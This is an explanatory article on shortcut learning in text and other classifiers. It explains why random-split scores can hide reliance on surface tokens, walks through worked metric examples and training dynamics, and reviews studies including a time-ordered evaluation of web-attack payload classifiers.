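# Shortcut learning in classifiers and what time-ordered tests reveal that random splits hide

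## Shortcuts, random splits and time-ordered splits

A supervised classifier is a program that learns to sort inputs into categories from examples that people have already sorted. It might label an email "spam", a news story "fake" or a record of network traffic "attack". During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs agree with the labels on the training examples. This agreement is weak evidence that the program will handle new inputs, because a program that only stored every example with its label would agree perfectly and be useless on anything else. Researchers therefore set aside some labelled examples before training and score the classifier on these, which are called the test set.

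Researchers most often use a random split, which chooses the test set by chance, for instance by shuffling the data and keeping 80% for training and 20% for testing. A random split ignores dates and sources. It assumes that training and test examples come from one distribution, meaning that the same process generated them and the same procedure sampled them. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. A high score under a random split supports the claim that the classifier works on more data from the same sources and period, but not that it will work on next year's data.

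### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouping failures that earlier researchers had studied under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. They define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions. In their toy example, a neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort these pictures by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A random split keeps the same arrangement in the test pictures, so all three rules score well and the score doesn't show which one the network has learned. When the researchers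 broke the link between location and category, a standard network fell to random guessing because it had learned location.

A random split exposes overfitting because an overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on an i.i.d. test set. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training data.

Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Failure under new conditions does not by itself show that a rule is a shortcut, because a sensible rule can also fail once the world has changed enough. A shortcut therefore needs to be defined as a decision rule that works on the dataset but fails when conditions change because it relies on something other than what the label means.

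In text, a shortcut is often a surface token, meaning a word, string or other literal fragment of the input. On one dataset of arguments, the language model BERT could beat chance at picking the correct line of argument by detecting the word "not". A surface pattern can also span several words. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes classifiers of film reviews that largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". The "3" is informative only when the words appear together and in order.

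A more everyday case comes from newsgroups, the discussion boards that preceded web forums. A standard dataset holds 18,846 posts from 20 boards, and the task is to name the board each post came from. The documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, uses four of the boards (atheism, religion, computer graphics and space) as an example. In scikit-learn's *Real world datasets*, a simple classifier that weighs individual words reaches a macro-F1 of 0.882, where 1 is perfect. An older page, scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, lists the words with the most weight. For the atheism board they include "atheists" and "god", but also "keith", "livesey" and "caltech", which come from the names and email addresses of people who happened to be posting at the time.

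Removing the headers, signature blocks and quoted passages from the test posts cut the score to 0.773. A classifier both trained and tested on stripped posts scored 0.770. The similar scores suggest that the original classifier had learned about as much as it could from the body of the posts, and that the stripped material supplied the other 11 points. The scikit-learn documentation's claim that with so many clues the classifiers "barely have to identify topics from text at all" seems too strong, since the model still scores 0.773 without those clues. Also, not all 11 points come from a shortcut, because headers include the subject line, which is a fair guide to a post's topic.

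### Splitting by date and by group

A time-ordered split puts examples from before a cut date in the training set and examples from after it in the test set. It is also called a temporal split or, as in *It's about Time* (2023), a study of rumour detection, a chronological split. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, distinguishes random from time-ordered splits by what each can show. A random split can show whether a model separates the classes, but not whether it "will work next month", because the training set includes future examples.

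Some researchers give each class its own cut date. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which evaluates programs that detect attacks in network traffic, uses the earliest 70% of each attack family for training and the latest 30% for testing. Unlike a single cut date for the whole dataset, this guarantees that the training and test sets have the same mix of classes and that no class appears for the first time in the test set.

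A group-disjoint split keeps all examples from one source, event, session or server together in either the training set or the test set. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) splits network traffic this way, by whole recordings, and compares the result with a random split of individual connections. The random split puts connections from the same recording in both sets, so the training set can contain near-copies of test examples. A group-disjoint split doesn't ensure that training examples come before test examples in time, and a time-ordered split can divide a session at the cutoff date, so neither design replaces the other.

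The split gap is the score under a random split minus the score under another split, with the model type and the metric held fixed:

split gap = score(random split) − score(other split)

Classifiers often do worse on new data than on a random split. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) found that models did worse on new samples of similar text than on random splits in all seven language tasks tested. One task was to assign news headlines to genres. Under a random split, the classifier made 68.1% fewer errors than random guessing would. On held-out headlines from the final year of the collection, it made 61.8% fewer. This 6.3-point gap does not identify its cause.

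Tests that use the same model and metric can still differ in more than the split. In *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (2026), the time-ordered and group-disjoint tests filled out short sequences differently from the random split, so the difference in scores combines the effects of the split and the filler. Tests can also differ in the amount of training data and the difficulty of the test set. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of online comment moderation, controls for both. It trained one classifier on earlier comments and another on an equal-sized set from the whole period, then tested both on the same later comments, excluding any used for training.

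### Scores

The size of a gap depends on the metric. Suppose a classifier sorts 100 posts from three boards, one large and one very small. In the invented numbers below, each row is a true class and each column is a predicted class.

| True board | Predicted motorcycles | Predicted baseball | Predicted space | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycles | 76 | 4 | 0 | 80 |
| Baseball | 3 | 12 | 0 | 15 |
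| Space | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions: (76 + 12 + 1) / 100 = 0.89. Precision and recall describe one class at a time. For baseball, precision is the share of posts with the prediction "baseball" that really are about baseball, 12 / 16 = 0.75. Recall is the share of real baseball posts that the classifier found, 12 / 15 = 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

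F1 is 0.77 for baseball, 0.93 for motorcycles and 0.33 for space. The classifier predicted space only once, correctly, so its precision for that class is 1.00, but it found only one in five space posts.

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the per-class F1 scores, here 0.68. Micro-F1 is a single F1 computed from the pooled correct and incorrect decisions of all classes, here 0.89. It equals accuracy whenever each example has exactly one label and the calculation includes every class, as in this case. When an example can have several labels, the two can differ, but micro-F1 still counts every decision equally, so common classes dominate it. scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* warns that the literature also uses the name macro-F1 for a second formula, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. On this table, that formula would give 0.75 instead of 0.68. If two papers used different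 formulas, a difference this large could be mistaken for a gap between random and time-ordered splits.

Now suppose that the classifier mislabels its one correctly classified space post as motorcycles. Accuracy drops by one point, to 0.88, while macro-F1 drops by 11 points, to 0.57. A reader who sees only accuracy would miss that the classifier no longer recognises one of its three classes. Le gives the extreme case for network security, where harmless traffic so outnumbers attacks that a program which labels everything harmless gets a good accuracy score.

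### What can change after a cut date

Temporal shift is any change over time in the inputs x, the labels y, or the relation between them.

The distribution of inputs, P(x), can change while the relation between input and label holds, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, after a new spacecraft launches, many posts about space may contain a name that appeared in no training post, and a classifier that had learned good topic words may still miss those posts. Søgaard and colleagues tested whether deliberately mismatched inputs could stand in for new data. They built splits that made training and test sentences as different as they could, but in four of their seven tasks the scores were still more optimistic than scores on new samples. They conclude that a shift in inputs alone does not account for the lower scores on new data.

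Class priors, P(y), are the shares of examples in each class, and they can change while the classifier's error rates on each class stay the same. For example, a detector might catch 90% of attacks and raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless requests. If half of the test requests are attacks, its precision is 0.95 and its F1 for the attack class is 0.92. If attacks make up 5%, precision falls to 0.49 and F1 to 0.63, a 29-point drop in F1 that involves no shortcut.

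The relation between input and label, P(y | x), can change. If Keith leaves the atheism board and starts to post about graphics, his name predicts the wrong board. This kind of change turns a shortcut into errors most directly, though a shortcut also stops helping when its token disappears. Meaningful cues can become less reliable as well, since words acquire new senses and institutions redraw their categories. These kinds of change overlap. When attacks become rarer, any given suspicious request is less likely to be an attack, so a change in priors usually alters P(y | x) as well.

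Finally, a single cut date may put classes in the test set that were absent from the training data, and a classifier cannot recognise them. This can lower scores far more than the passage of time does. In the split by attack family in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, three types of detector caught between 96.2% and 99.8% of later attacks from families that they had trained on. When the researchers withheld a family from training altogether, average detection was between 18.2% and 69.6%. The later traffic came from the same recordings as the earlier traffic, so the experiment gives little evidence about the effect of months or years. It does show that when a test mixes new classes with later dates, a drop caused by the new classes could be mistaken for an effect of time. According to *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks*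 (2026), Biswas (2026) found that scores on another traffic dataset collapsed under a single cut date, and a comparison with class-by-class cuts showed that the cause was attack families absent from training.

### From a split gap to a cause

A gap can appear even when the world has not changed. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a dataset of only completed clinical trials. If the trials are sorted by start date, the most recent ones are short, because longer trials that began at the same time are still running. A test set of the most recent trials would therefore hold too many short, small ones. The researchers sorted by completion date instead, which reduced the mismatch.

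The opposite error is to conclude from a small gap, or a high score on later data, that a classifier has not learned shortcuts. The newsgroup dataset already has a time-ordered split, with every test post later than the training posts. The classifier still scored 0.882 because enough of the same people were still writing to the same boards. Their names were time-stable cues, features whose link with the label is the same before and after the cut date. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in data from electricity networks. Each class was recorded in its own session, so any quirk of a session could reveal the class, and splitting each session into earlier and later parts leaves the quirk on both sides. The paper treats its detection scores on that dataset as an upper bound.

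A gap between random-split and time-ordered scores can have several causes, and a shortcut can be present without a gap. The newsgroup example partly shows how to test whether a shortcut is one of the causes. Its main comparison used the same classifier, posts and dates but removed the suspect material, so the passage of time cannot explain the fall from 0.882 to 0.773. But it removed the subject lines along with the posters' names, and a more precise test would have removed only the names.

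## Why training settles on a surface token

The newsgroup classifier gave high weights to "keith" and "livesey" because those names helped it reproduce the labels. A learning algorithm uses only the inputs and labels, and it adjusts the classifier to reduce the training loss, an average penalty that grows as the classifier's outputs move away from the labels. A token that predicts the label lowers this loss equally well whether it does so because of its meaning or because of who happened to be posting that year.

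### The weight update for one token

Logistic regression shows the process in its simplest form. It gives every token a weight, combines the weights into a score, and converts the score into the probability p that an input belongs to class A:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here w is a token's weight, and x is +1 if the input contains the token and −1 if it doesn't. The label y is 1 for class A and 0 for class B. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. Gradient descent, the standard training method, lowers it in small steps. For a single example, each step changes a weight by

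change in w = learning rate × (y − p) × x

where the learning rate is a small constant. In networks with a hidden layer, as Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) show in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, the same error term, y − p, scales the update of every weight.

Before training, all weights are zero, so p is 0.5 for every input. A class A example with the token raises the token's weight, because y − p and x are both positive. A class B example without the token also raises it, because both are negative. Only class A examples without the token and class B examples with it lower the weight. The weight therefore grows fastest for the token that agrees with the label most often, regardless of what the token means.

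A larger input also makes the token's contribution to the score grow faster. Suppose x were 3 instead of 1, for instance because the classifier counts repetitions and the token occurs three times. Each update to the weight would be three times as large, and the weight would be multiplied by 3 again in the score, so the token's contribution would at first grow nine times as fast.

A token can also correlate with a label by chance. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) analyses naive Bayes, a classifier that sets each token's weight from its frequency in each class. Some tokens that are equally common in both classes will happen to appear more often in one class's training examples, and a larger vocabulary will contain more of these tokens. A random split can expose these chance correlations, as it does other overfitting, because they don't carry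 over to the test set.

### A token against a meaningful cue

Suppose two classes are equally common. A token occurs in 90% of class A and 10% of class B, and a meaningful cue occurs in 80% of class A and 20% of class B. Within each class, the token and the cue are independent, so inputs with the token are as likely to have the cue as inputs without it.

On the first training step, the average push on the token's weight is 0.40 times the learning rate, and on the cue's weight 0.30 times. With enough data, the weights settle at the log-odds of each feature:

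token: ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20

meaningful cue: ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

| Token | Meaningful cue | Share of class A | Share of class B | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 72% | 2% | +3.58 | A |
| Present | Absent | 18% | 8% | +0.81 | A |
| Absent | Present | 8% | 18% | −0.81 | B |
| Absent | Absent | 2% | 72% | −3.58 | B |

When the token and the meaningful cue disagree, the classifier always follows the token, and the cue changes only how confident it is. Its accuracy is 90%, the same as that of a classifier that uses the token alone. This is also the best possible accuracy on these data, because the token is right in 18 out of 26 cases where the two features disagree.

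The meaningful cue reduces the loss less once the classifier uses the token. Random guessing gives an average loss of 0.693. The cue alone lowers this to 0.500, a reduction of 0.193. The token alone lowers it to 0.325, and adding the cue then lowers it to 0.252, a further reduction of 0.073.

Now suppose we apply the classifier to data from after a cut date. The meaningful cue still occurs in 80% of class A and 20% of class B, but the token may have changed.

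| The token after the cut date | Accuracy of the trained classifier | Accuracy of the meaningful cue alone | Split gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its link with the label | 90% | 80% | 0 points |
| Becomes equally common in both classes | 50% | 80% | 40 points |
| Vanishes | 50% | 80% | 40 points |

If the token stays linked to the label in later data, a time-ordered split does not reveal the shortcut. The classifier that uses the token scores higher than one that uses only the meaningful cue, so a researcher who compared the two on later data would choose the one with the shortcut.

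If the token becomes equally common in both classes, the classifier still predicts class A when the token is present and class B when it is absent. If the token now occurs in 30% of each class, for example, the classifier gets 30% of class A and 70% of class B right, which averages 50%. Any other shared frequency gives the same average.

If the token disappears, its absence subtracts 2.20 from every score. The meaningful cue can add back only 1.39, so every score is negative and the classifier labels every input B. Accuracy is the same as in the previous case, but macro-F1 is 0.33, compared with 0.50 if the token occurs in half of each class. This failure is also easier to repair. Inputs with the meaningful cue score −0.81 and those without it score −3.58, so moving the decision threshold from 0 to −2 would restore 80% accuracy.

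The classifier is identical in all three futures. Its score on a time-ordered test depends both on how heavily it relies on the token and on what happens to the token later.

### Gradient starvation

In this example, logistic regression eventually gives the meaningful cue its full weight. A neural network may give it much less, because once the network predicts an example correctly and confidently from the token, the error term y − p is close to zero. The example then hardly changes any weight, including those that would detect the meaningful cue. If training first brought the token's weight to 2.20 and left the cue's at zero, the average push on the cue's weight would fall from 0.30 to 0.11. Some push remains because the token is wrong for 10% of examples. If the token predicted every label correctly, the push would shrink towards zero.

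Tachet des Combes and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation. They analysed a class in which every example has one feature and only a share λ also has a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so each is enough to identify the class. The second feature's weights grow only on examples that contain it, where the first feature has already reduced the error. Under the paper's assumptions, the second feature therefore contributes at most λ times as much to the score as the first. If λ is 0.1 and training stops when the network is 99.99% confident about every example in the class, its confidence that an input with only the second feature belongs to the class is at most 72%.

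Researchers brightened the dogs and darkened the cats in a set of photographs. A network trained on these pictures correctly classified 100% of test pictures altered the same way and 43.2% of unaltered ones. The training pictures still showed the animals' shapes, but the network had evidently learned little from them that it could use without the brightness cue.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a more general result. They considered two overlapping features of different strength, where strength measures how strongly a feature drives learning. Let s₁ be the strength of the stronger feature and z₂ the network's final response to the weaker one. Then

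dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening one feature can make a network respond less to another, even though the other hasn't changed. A proof of this effect covers two-class problems and very wide networks, which behave almost as if they were linear in their weights. The effect also appeared in an ordinary small network trained to separate two groups of points. When a slight shift let a straight line separate the groups, the network used the points' horizontal position and ignored their vertical position. Training for longer or adding common safeguards against overfitting didn't change this.

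Their experiment with coloured digits, in which a network had to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9, resembles the 90/80 example. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training images, while deliberate errors in the labels limited any rule using shape to 75% accuracy. In the test images, colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, while one trained on grey images scored 73.0% in the test. Colour was the better predictor during training, so starvation isn't needed to explain why the network preferred it, though it may help explain why shape had so little influence.

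Pezeshki and colleagues imagine a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network can get every move right by learning to read the arrows, and then has no errors left from which to learn chess. They see the failure to learn chess as the problem, since knowing about arrows is harmless in itself. Their proposed remedy, Spectral Decoupling, therefore penalises large output scores so that the network can still learn other features.

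*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) draws a similar distinction between promoting the shortcut and degrading the meaningful feature. Logistic regression in the 90/80 example only promotes the token, so a new threshold can recover accuracy when the token disappears. If starvation has kept the meaningful cue's weights small, a new threshold may recover much less.

Starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature is as reliable in the test data as in the training data, ignoring weaker features helps keep the network from fitting noise. This is the case with a random split, and also with a time-ordered split if the token remains as predictive of the label.

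### Simple and easily extracted cues

In the 90/80 example the token was the better predictor, but a network can also rely on a worse predictor when a better one is available. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets with one simple feature and several complex ones. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary between the classes needs. The simple feature needed only a single cut-off, while each complex feature divided its range into five or seven alternating bands.

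To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values across the test examples, which broke its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance. Shuffling all the complex features made almost no difference, although any one of them could predict every label. The preference for the simple feature persisted when the researchers added noise that limited it to 95% accuracy. This last result comes from artificial data, and real features rarely differ so cleanly in complexity.

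Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They generated inputs from a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut, which they made more available by scaling it up. They then compared each model with the statistically best classifier, since some use of a weaker feature can be justified. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature, networks relied on it more than the best classifier did. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more.

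Hermann and colleagues worked with numbers and images, so their results apply to text only by analogy. A string that appears unchanged in every document from one source is probably easy to extract, while a meaningful cue such as sarcasm depends on many words and their order. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports experiments in which a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label increased.

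More data can weaken the preference for simple cues. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels:

total cost = cost of describing the rule + N × average extra cost per label

A complex rule takes more bits to describe than a simple one but may predict each label better. If it takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per label, the rule and labels together take fewer bits after 10,000 training examples. On images of digits with planted colours and watermarks, neural networks switched from one feature to another in the order this theory predicts.

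More data helps a model learn the meaningful rule only if that rule predicts better than the token. In the 90/80 example, the token is probably both simpler and more predictive, so no amount of data from the same period would make the meaningful cue alone the better choice. Marty and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, that with enough data a network may learn complex features specific to one source that predict better than the meaningful ones.

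Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that a stronger shortcut sometimes helps a network learn the true rule. They trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer was odd or even. When the shortcut agreed with the label in 50% of training examples, which is no better than chance, none of 30 two-layer networks with two attention heads learned the true rule. When it agreed in 90%, 23 of 30 did. For one-layer networks with a single head, the same increase reduced the number that learned the rule from 10 of 30 to none.

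Chou and Hoang's explanation starts from the same vanishing errors that cause starvation. Once a network has learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it produce almost no updates. The exceptions then dominate the updates, with gradients 9 to 17 times as large, and a network with enough capacity can reorganise around them. The measurements are consistent with this account, but Chou and Hoang haven't tested it by intervening in training. Their task also differs from the 90/80 example. Its true rule predicts every label, so a network can reduce its loss by abandoning the shortcut, whereas abandoning the token in the 90/80 example would raise the loss because the meaningful cue is right only 80% of the time.

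### Experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers can plant a shortcut in training data to test whether a model learns it. In 2021, Bastings and colleagues did this with two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They sampled some of the texts, inserted tokens such as "#0" or "#1", and set the label to match the tokens regardless of what the text said. Adding these examples made each dataset 20% larger. BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network, scored at least 99.7% on test examples made the same way after training on the enlarged datasets, while networks trained only on the original data scored 50%.

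Planting the tokens lowered average accuracy on ordinary test examples by no more than 0.6 points, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the shortcut. But in the planted training examples, the rest of the text gave no information about the label. The experiment therefore shows that these networks learn a token when nothing else predicts the label. It does not show that they would learn the token rather than the meaning if both predicted it.

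Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, tested whether a classifier would rely on a token rather than on meaning. They inserted "honestly" into a share of training reviews that rose with the star rating, from none of the one-star reviews to all of the five-star reviews. BERT's accuracy was 63.4% on test reviews with the same pattern and 36.4% on reviews with the pattern reversed. On a dataset of emotions, it fell from 91.4% to 20.3%. An attribution method, which estimates how much each token contributes to a prediction, gave "honestly" an average score of 1.58 towards five stars. The average for other tokens was close to zero.

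On the emotions data, the language model Llama 3 had a smaller drop in macro-F1 (from 0.71 to 0.49) than BERT (from 0.83 to 0.35). Larger models were not always more robust, as the larger of two Llama 2 models had the bigger drop when the planted cue was a writing style. For most cues, weakening the link between cue and label in training made the drop smaller. Reversing that link in the test data is a harsher test than removing it, and would cut accuracy to 10% in the 90/80 example.

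Some researchers expected generative classifiers to resist shortcuts better than discriminative ones. A discriminative classifier learns the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier learns how probable the text is under each label and chooses the label that makes it most probable. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, using film reviews that a language model had rewritten as Gen Z slang or mock Shakespeare. In training, up to 90% of positive reviews were in slang and up to 90% of negative ones were in Shakespearean style. In the test, they assigned styles at random, which corresponds to the future where the token is equally common in both classes.

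The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of sentiment and style. When sentiment and style were most strongly linked, it was about 0.27 for BERT, the discriminative classifier, and near zero for a generative classifier built on GPT-2. The reported overall accuracy was about 0.90 for both, probably on a different test set. If the four groups were equal in size, near-zero accuracy in one would limit overall accuracy to about 0.75.

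BERT and GPT-2 differ in size, design and pretraining, so comparing them can't show how much the generative method itself matters. Kasa and colleagues also compared small networks of nearly equal size on artificial data, and the generative ones again did worse. They suggest that a generative classifier has to model everything that goes with a label, including style, while a discriminative one can ignore features that don't help predict the label.

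In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) planted cues by selecting recordings instead of altering them. For each of five target sounds, they trained one classifier on clips that also contained a second sound, such as laughter with applause, and another on clips without the second sound. They tested both classifiers on both kinds of clip. Each score below is the average of the recall for the target sound and the recall for everything else.

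| Target and accompanying sound | Trained with it, tested with it | Trained with it, tested without it | Trained without it, tested with it | Trained without it, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
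| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |

For four of the five pairs, classifiers trained with the accompanying sound did significantly worse without it, and Bolaños and colleagues conclude that these classifiers had learned the shortcut. The exception was dogs and clocks, perhaps because a ticking clock is harder to extract than a bark, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

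The two kinds of test clip could differ in difficulty, so the classifiers trained without the accompanying sound serve as a check. For liquids, they scored the same on both kinds, so the 27-point loss in the other classifier is strong evidence of a shortcut. For birds, they also did worse on clips without wind, by 8 points, so part of the 18-point loss probably reflects harder clips. Each test set had only about 50 clips per class, and the margins of error are between 4 and 8 points.

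Planting a cue in the training data can prove that a training procedure adopts it, because the researcher knows the cue, controls its link with the label and can train a comparison model without it. Planting can't show how often natural datasets contain such cues or how much of a classifier's score depends on them. An artificial token such as "#0" has no other use and can predict the label perfectly. A real product name is one of thousands of words the classifier could use, often appears alongside related names, and may carry some legitimate information about the label. Selecting natural recordings comes closer to real conditions, but the researchers still chose how often the two sounds occurred together.

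Natural data can show a similar pattern, but the cause is less certain. Kasa and colleagues also tested classifiers on online comments, where mentions of groups such as Muslims or women correlate with toxicity labels. A pretrained BERT classified 93.0% of comments correctly overall but only 44.8% in its worst group. The model may have relied on the mentions, or the comments in that group may be harder to judge.

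None of these experiments used dates. The researchers removed, shuffled or reversed the cue themselves.

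## What the largest classes hide when web attacks are sorted by type

Firewalls record when each attack arrived, so researchers can test a classifier on later attacks instead of planting or reversing a cue themselves. Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with 601,518 malicious web requests from a security vendor. They trained classifiers to sort the text of each request, or payload, into 15 types of attack, then scored them under a random split and a time-ordered split with a cut date of 1 January 2023.

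A payload can contain both meaningful cues and shortcuts. Suppose an attacker requests "/gallery/view.php?file=../../etc/passwd" from a server. Each "../" moves up one folder, so the attacker is trying to read files outside the part of the server that is open to visitors. Directory traversal attacks work this way, so "../" is a meaningful cue for a classifier, even though it is a surface token. The word "gallery" only names the program under attack, but it can become a shortcut if most training payloads aimed at that program are traversal attacks. The name then predicts the label until someone finds a different kind of flaw in the program.

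The 15 types differ greatly in size.

| Type of attack | Payloads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 166,359 | 27.7% |
| Injection | 143,112 | 23.8% |
| Information disclosure | 113,851 | 18.9% |
| Directory traversal | 90,636 | 15.1% |
| Cross-site scripting | 53,261 | 8.9% |
| Scanner | 14,654 | 2.4% |
| Webshell | 10,684 | 1.8% |
| Remote file inclusion | 5,515 | 0.9% |
| Seven other types together | 3,446 | 0.6% |

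Huang and colleagues compared four methods. The simplest counts the words in a payload, gives more weight to words that occur in few payloads, and feeds the result to a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Another retrains CodeBERT, a language model for program code, to predict the type. A nearest-neighbour method turns each payload into a list of numbers called an embedding, finds the labelled payloads with the most similar embeddings, and takes a majority vote of their labels. The fourth, SALM, is the researchers' own.

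All four methods exceeded 84% accuracy under the random split, and almost every attack type had a high F1. On the later payloads, accuracy ranged from 48.9% to 68.1% and macro-F1 from 20.9% to 30.1%. Accuracy was therefore more than 15 points lower than under the random split for the method that did best on the later payloads, and more than 35 points lower for the one that did worst.

### Matching payloads to descriptions

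Huang and colleagues designed SALM to make classifiers depend less on strings specific to the training data. They first train a network on 29,675 written descriptions of vulnerabilities, moving the embeddings of descriptions of the same type closer together and those of different types further apart. They then freeze these embeddings and train a second network to place each payload near the descriptions that match it. To classify a new payload, SALM picks the closest of 15 short reference texts, one per type. The text for directory traversal contains the phrase "enabling attackers to retrieve sensitive files" but no product name, version or exploit string.

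On the later payloads, SALM had a macro-F1 of 30.1%, against 29.8% for word counts, but the two methods differed more on individual types. SALM's F1 was 78.6% for directory traversal and 70.8% for information disclosure, while no other method exceeded 63.0% on either. SALM therefore led word counts by at least 23 F1 points on these two types combined. Its average lead of 0.3 points over 15 types equals only 4.5 points in total, so word counts must have led by at least about 19 points in total across the other 13.

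The paper describes SALM's advantage as concentrated in "mid-frequency classes", but both of these types are among the four largest. Every method had an F1 near zero for trojans, webshells and remote file inclusion, so SALM did little for the rare types that pull macro-F1 down.

It may also have kept some shortcuts. The reference texts are generic, but the first-stage descriptions often contain product names and exploit strings. If most descriptions of the gallery program concern traversal, a network can learn to associate "gallery" with traversal from them, just as it could from payloads.

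Huang and colleagues also tested the methods on 11,000 artificial payloads, which three language models wrote from fragments of real attacks. Each of the 11 attack types had 1,000 payloads, so no type could dominate the average. SALM seemed to keep some of its advantage. But the artificial set left out code execution, the largest type in the real data. Its payloads also had no dates, so the test can't show whether SALM holds up better over time.

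### How a large class dominates accuracy

Suppose a test set has 900 items of one type, 80 of another and 20 of a third. Under a random split, the classifier recognises 95% of each type. On later data with the same mix, it recognises 90% of the largest type and none of the others, but its overall accuracy is still 81%.

| Type | Items | Recall, random split | Recall, later data | Points of accuracy lost | Points of mean recall lost |
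|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 900 | 95% | 90% | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Medium | 80 | 95% | 0% | 7.6 | 31.7 |
| Small | 20 | 95% | 0% | 1.9 | 31.7 |
| All | 1,000 | 95% | 30% (mean) | 14.0 | 65.0 |

Accuracy falls from 95% to 81%, but mean recall (the unweighted average of recall across the three types) falls much further, from 95% to 30%. If the classifier labels all the medium and small items it misses as the large type, macro-F1 is also about 30%.

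The four largest types make up 85% of the payloads in the vendor's data. If the later payloads had the same mix, a classifier could recognise those four types perfectly, miss every payload of the other 11 and still be 85% accurate, with a mean recall of 27%. Missing every payload of the seven smallest types would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point, even though those types account for nearly half of the 15 recall scores in the mean.

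If the mix of types stayed the same, failures on the 11 smaller types can't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Those types make up only 14.6% of payloads, so misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by at most 14.6 points, and even the most accurate method lost more than that. Either recall also fell on the large types, or they made up a much smaller share of the later payloads.

Other security studies show the same masking even when the training and test data cover the same dates. In *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?*, harmless traffic made up 88.5% of the examples. Under a random split, almost every model had a weighted F1, which averages the per-class scores in proportion to class size, close to 1. Yet infiltration attacks, which had only four training examples, were essentially undetectable for all the models.

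Macro-F1 can hide a classifier's failure on rare attack types if researchers merge those types with others before computing it. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* reports a macro-F1 of 92.58% for a classifier that detected none of the test examples of DNS beaconing, in which an infected device contacts its controller through internet address lookups. The average covered two classes, "attack" and "benign", and DNS beaconing made up 0.2% of the attacks. The failure appeared only in the recall scores for individual attack types.

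Macro-F1 can also make a classifier look worse than it is. Huang and colleagues write that their average weights all 15 types equally, but their per-type results list only the types that occur in the later data. If the average counts absent types as zero, then with three types absent, for example, even a perfect classifier would score only 80%.

### Tokens that persist in large classes

A large class can also hide a shortcut because its tokens are still useful after the cut date. On the later payloads, word counts did about as well as SALM, or better, for the two largest types, code execution and injection. Huang and colleagues suggest the likely reason is that these types have stable tokens. A type with many training payloads probably covers many attacks on many products, so a later payload is more likely to contain a string that the classifier has already linked with the right type.

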